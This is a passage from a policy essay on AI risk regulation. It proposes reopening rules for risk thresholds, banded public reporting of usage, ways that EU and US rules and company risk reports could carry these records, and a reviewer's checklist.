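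The reopening rule removes most of the reward for dividing conversations into smaller ones. If dividing them doubled the count to 1 billion, the threshold would fall from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million. Measured harm and permitted harm per conversation would both halve, so the company would be no closer to meeting the threshold. The rule works because total harm, which is the number of conversations multiplied by the harm per conversation, stays the same however the conversations are divided. If the standard limits individual risk, the regulator has to recount the heavy user's conversations in the same way.

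A company could still gain in the months before the threshold adjusts, or while its count stays below the trigger. The rule also doesn't stop a company from leaving harms out of the count, so auditors should spend more time on unreported injuries than on the definition of a conversation.

### Report use in bands

All of this depends on someone outside the company knowing how much people use the service. Companies may object that usage figures would help their competitors. The objection has some force for detailed figures, because a rival could tell from a monthly count of health conversations which new features had succeeded. It is weaker for rough totals, which companies often announce themselves when the totals are high.

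As a compromise, the company could give the regulator and the auditor exact monthly counts, and the regulator could publish only a band, perhaps three months later. If one band ran from 100 million to 1 billion conversations a year, use could grow ninefold, from 110 million to 990 million, without changing the published band. If each band's upper end is twice its lower end, such as 500 million to 1 billion, use can at most double before the band changes.

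The regulator can then derive the threshold from the top of the band. A service with 510 million conversations would face a threshold of 1 in 20 million, almost twice as strict as its real use requires. If the company finds that unfair, it can publish the exact count. It could still keep the count secret, but the result would be a stricter threshold for the company rather than more risk for its users.

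Bands also let readers add up usage across companies. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion has focused on individual companies' procedures, although society bears the combined risk from all of them. If five health services each reported between 500 million and 1 billion conversations, readers would know that the total was between 2.5 billion and 5 billion. They could then check whether a common limit of 50 harms still matched a threshold of 1 in 10 million, which would permit 250 to 500 harms at that volume.

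### Existing duties that could carry the record

The EU code of practice comes closest. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories must also explain in a report on each model why they proceeded. But the code lets a company express its risk estimate in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A company could also give a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, which would already fill in part of the record.

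The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so it would not bind a company that builds a health service on someone else's model. The chapter could include a limit on the yearly risk of a catastrophe, but a limit on bad medical advice would have to go elsewhere, such as in the risk management that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

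The Act provides a precedent for counting use. Its criteria for treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk include the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure this "reach", because some risks, such as those from biased answers, depend on how widely people use a model, even if its abilities are ordinary. A regulator that collects these figures to classify models could also use them to reopen thresholds.

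American state laws are a weaker starting point. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that violate their own published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote its exposure assumption into its framework would make the assumption enforceable. That gives a cautious lawyer good reason to leave it out, so legislators would have to require every company to state it. An audit duty would help only after that, because an auditor can't compare a company's logs with an assumption nobody has written down.

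Company risk reports could change fastest. Anthropic's policy already commits it to a report every three to six months, so adding a usage band and a total risk limit would need no new law. But the company would choose its own limit, and Caputo and colleagues expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, especially with their most capable systems. A voluntary report would be a good way to test the format before a regulator requires it.

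| Part of the procedure | Already established or recommended | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Record of inputs | Written risk assessments with explicit assumptions, for US chemical regulators | The exposure assumption for AI, with a named person for each input |
| Before-and-after table | Changelogs and versioned risk registers | Recalculating the threshold one input at a time |
| Reopening rule | Periodic review, and reassessment when threats or abilities change | A trigger based on measured use, and a threshold that tightens by default |
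| Usage reports | User counts as a criterion in the EU AI Act | Regular public bands, with exact counts for the regulator |

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Find the total risk limit, the exposure assumption, the unit, the definition of severity and the safety margin. Treat any that are missing as unknown, even if the threshold looks strict.
2. Recalculate the threshold from them. If the result differs from the published one, ask which input the drafters left out.
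3. Check that each estimate has a source and each decision has a name beside it, and that the company bound by the standard did not choose the limit.
4. Ask who set the default for every input that nobody has measured, and what the threshold would be under the cautious alternative.
5. In a revision, put the corrected estimates into the old standard and leave everything else alone. Compare that threshold with the one the drafters propose.
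6. Look for changed definitions of harm, of the unit and of the baseline, and restate the old limit in the new terms.
7. Compare assumed use with the latest count, converted to a yearly rate. Multiply the count by the threshold and the severity to get the harm that the standard permits today.
8. Find the level of use that reopens the threshold, and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline.
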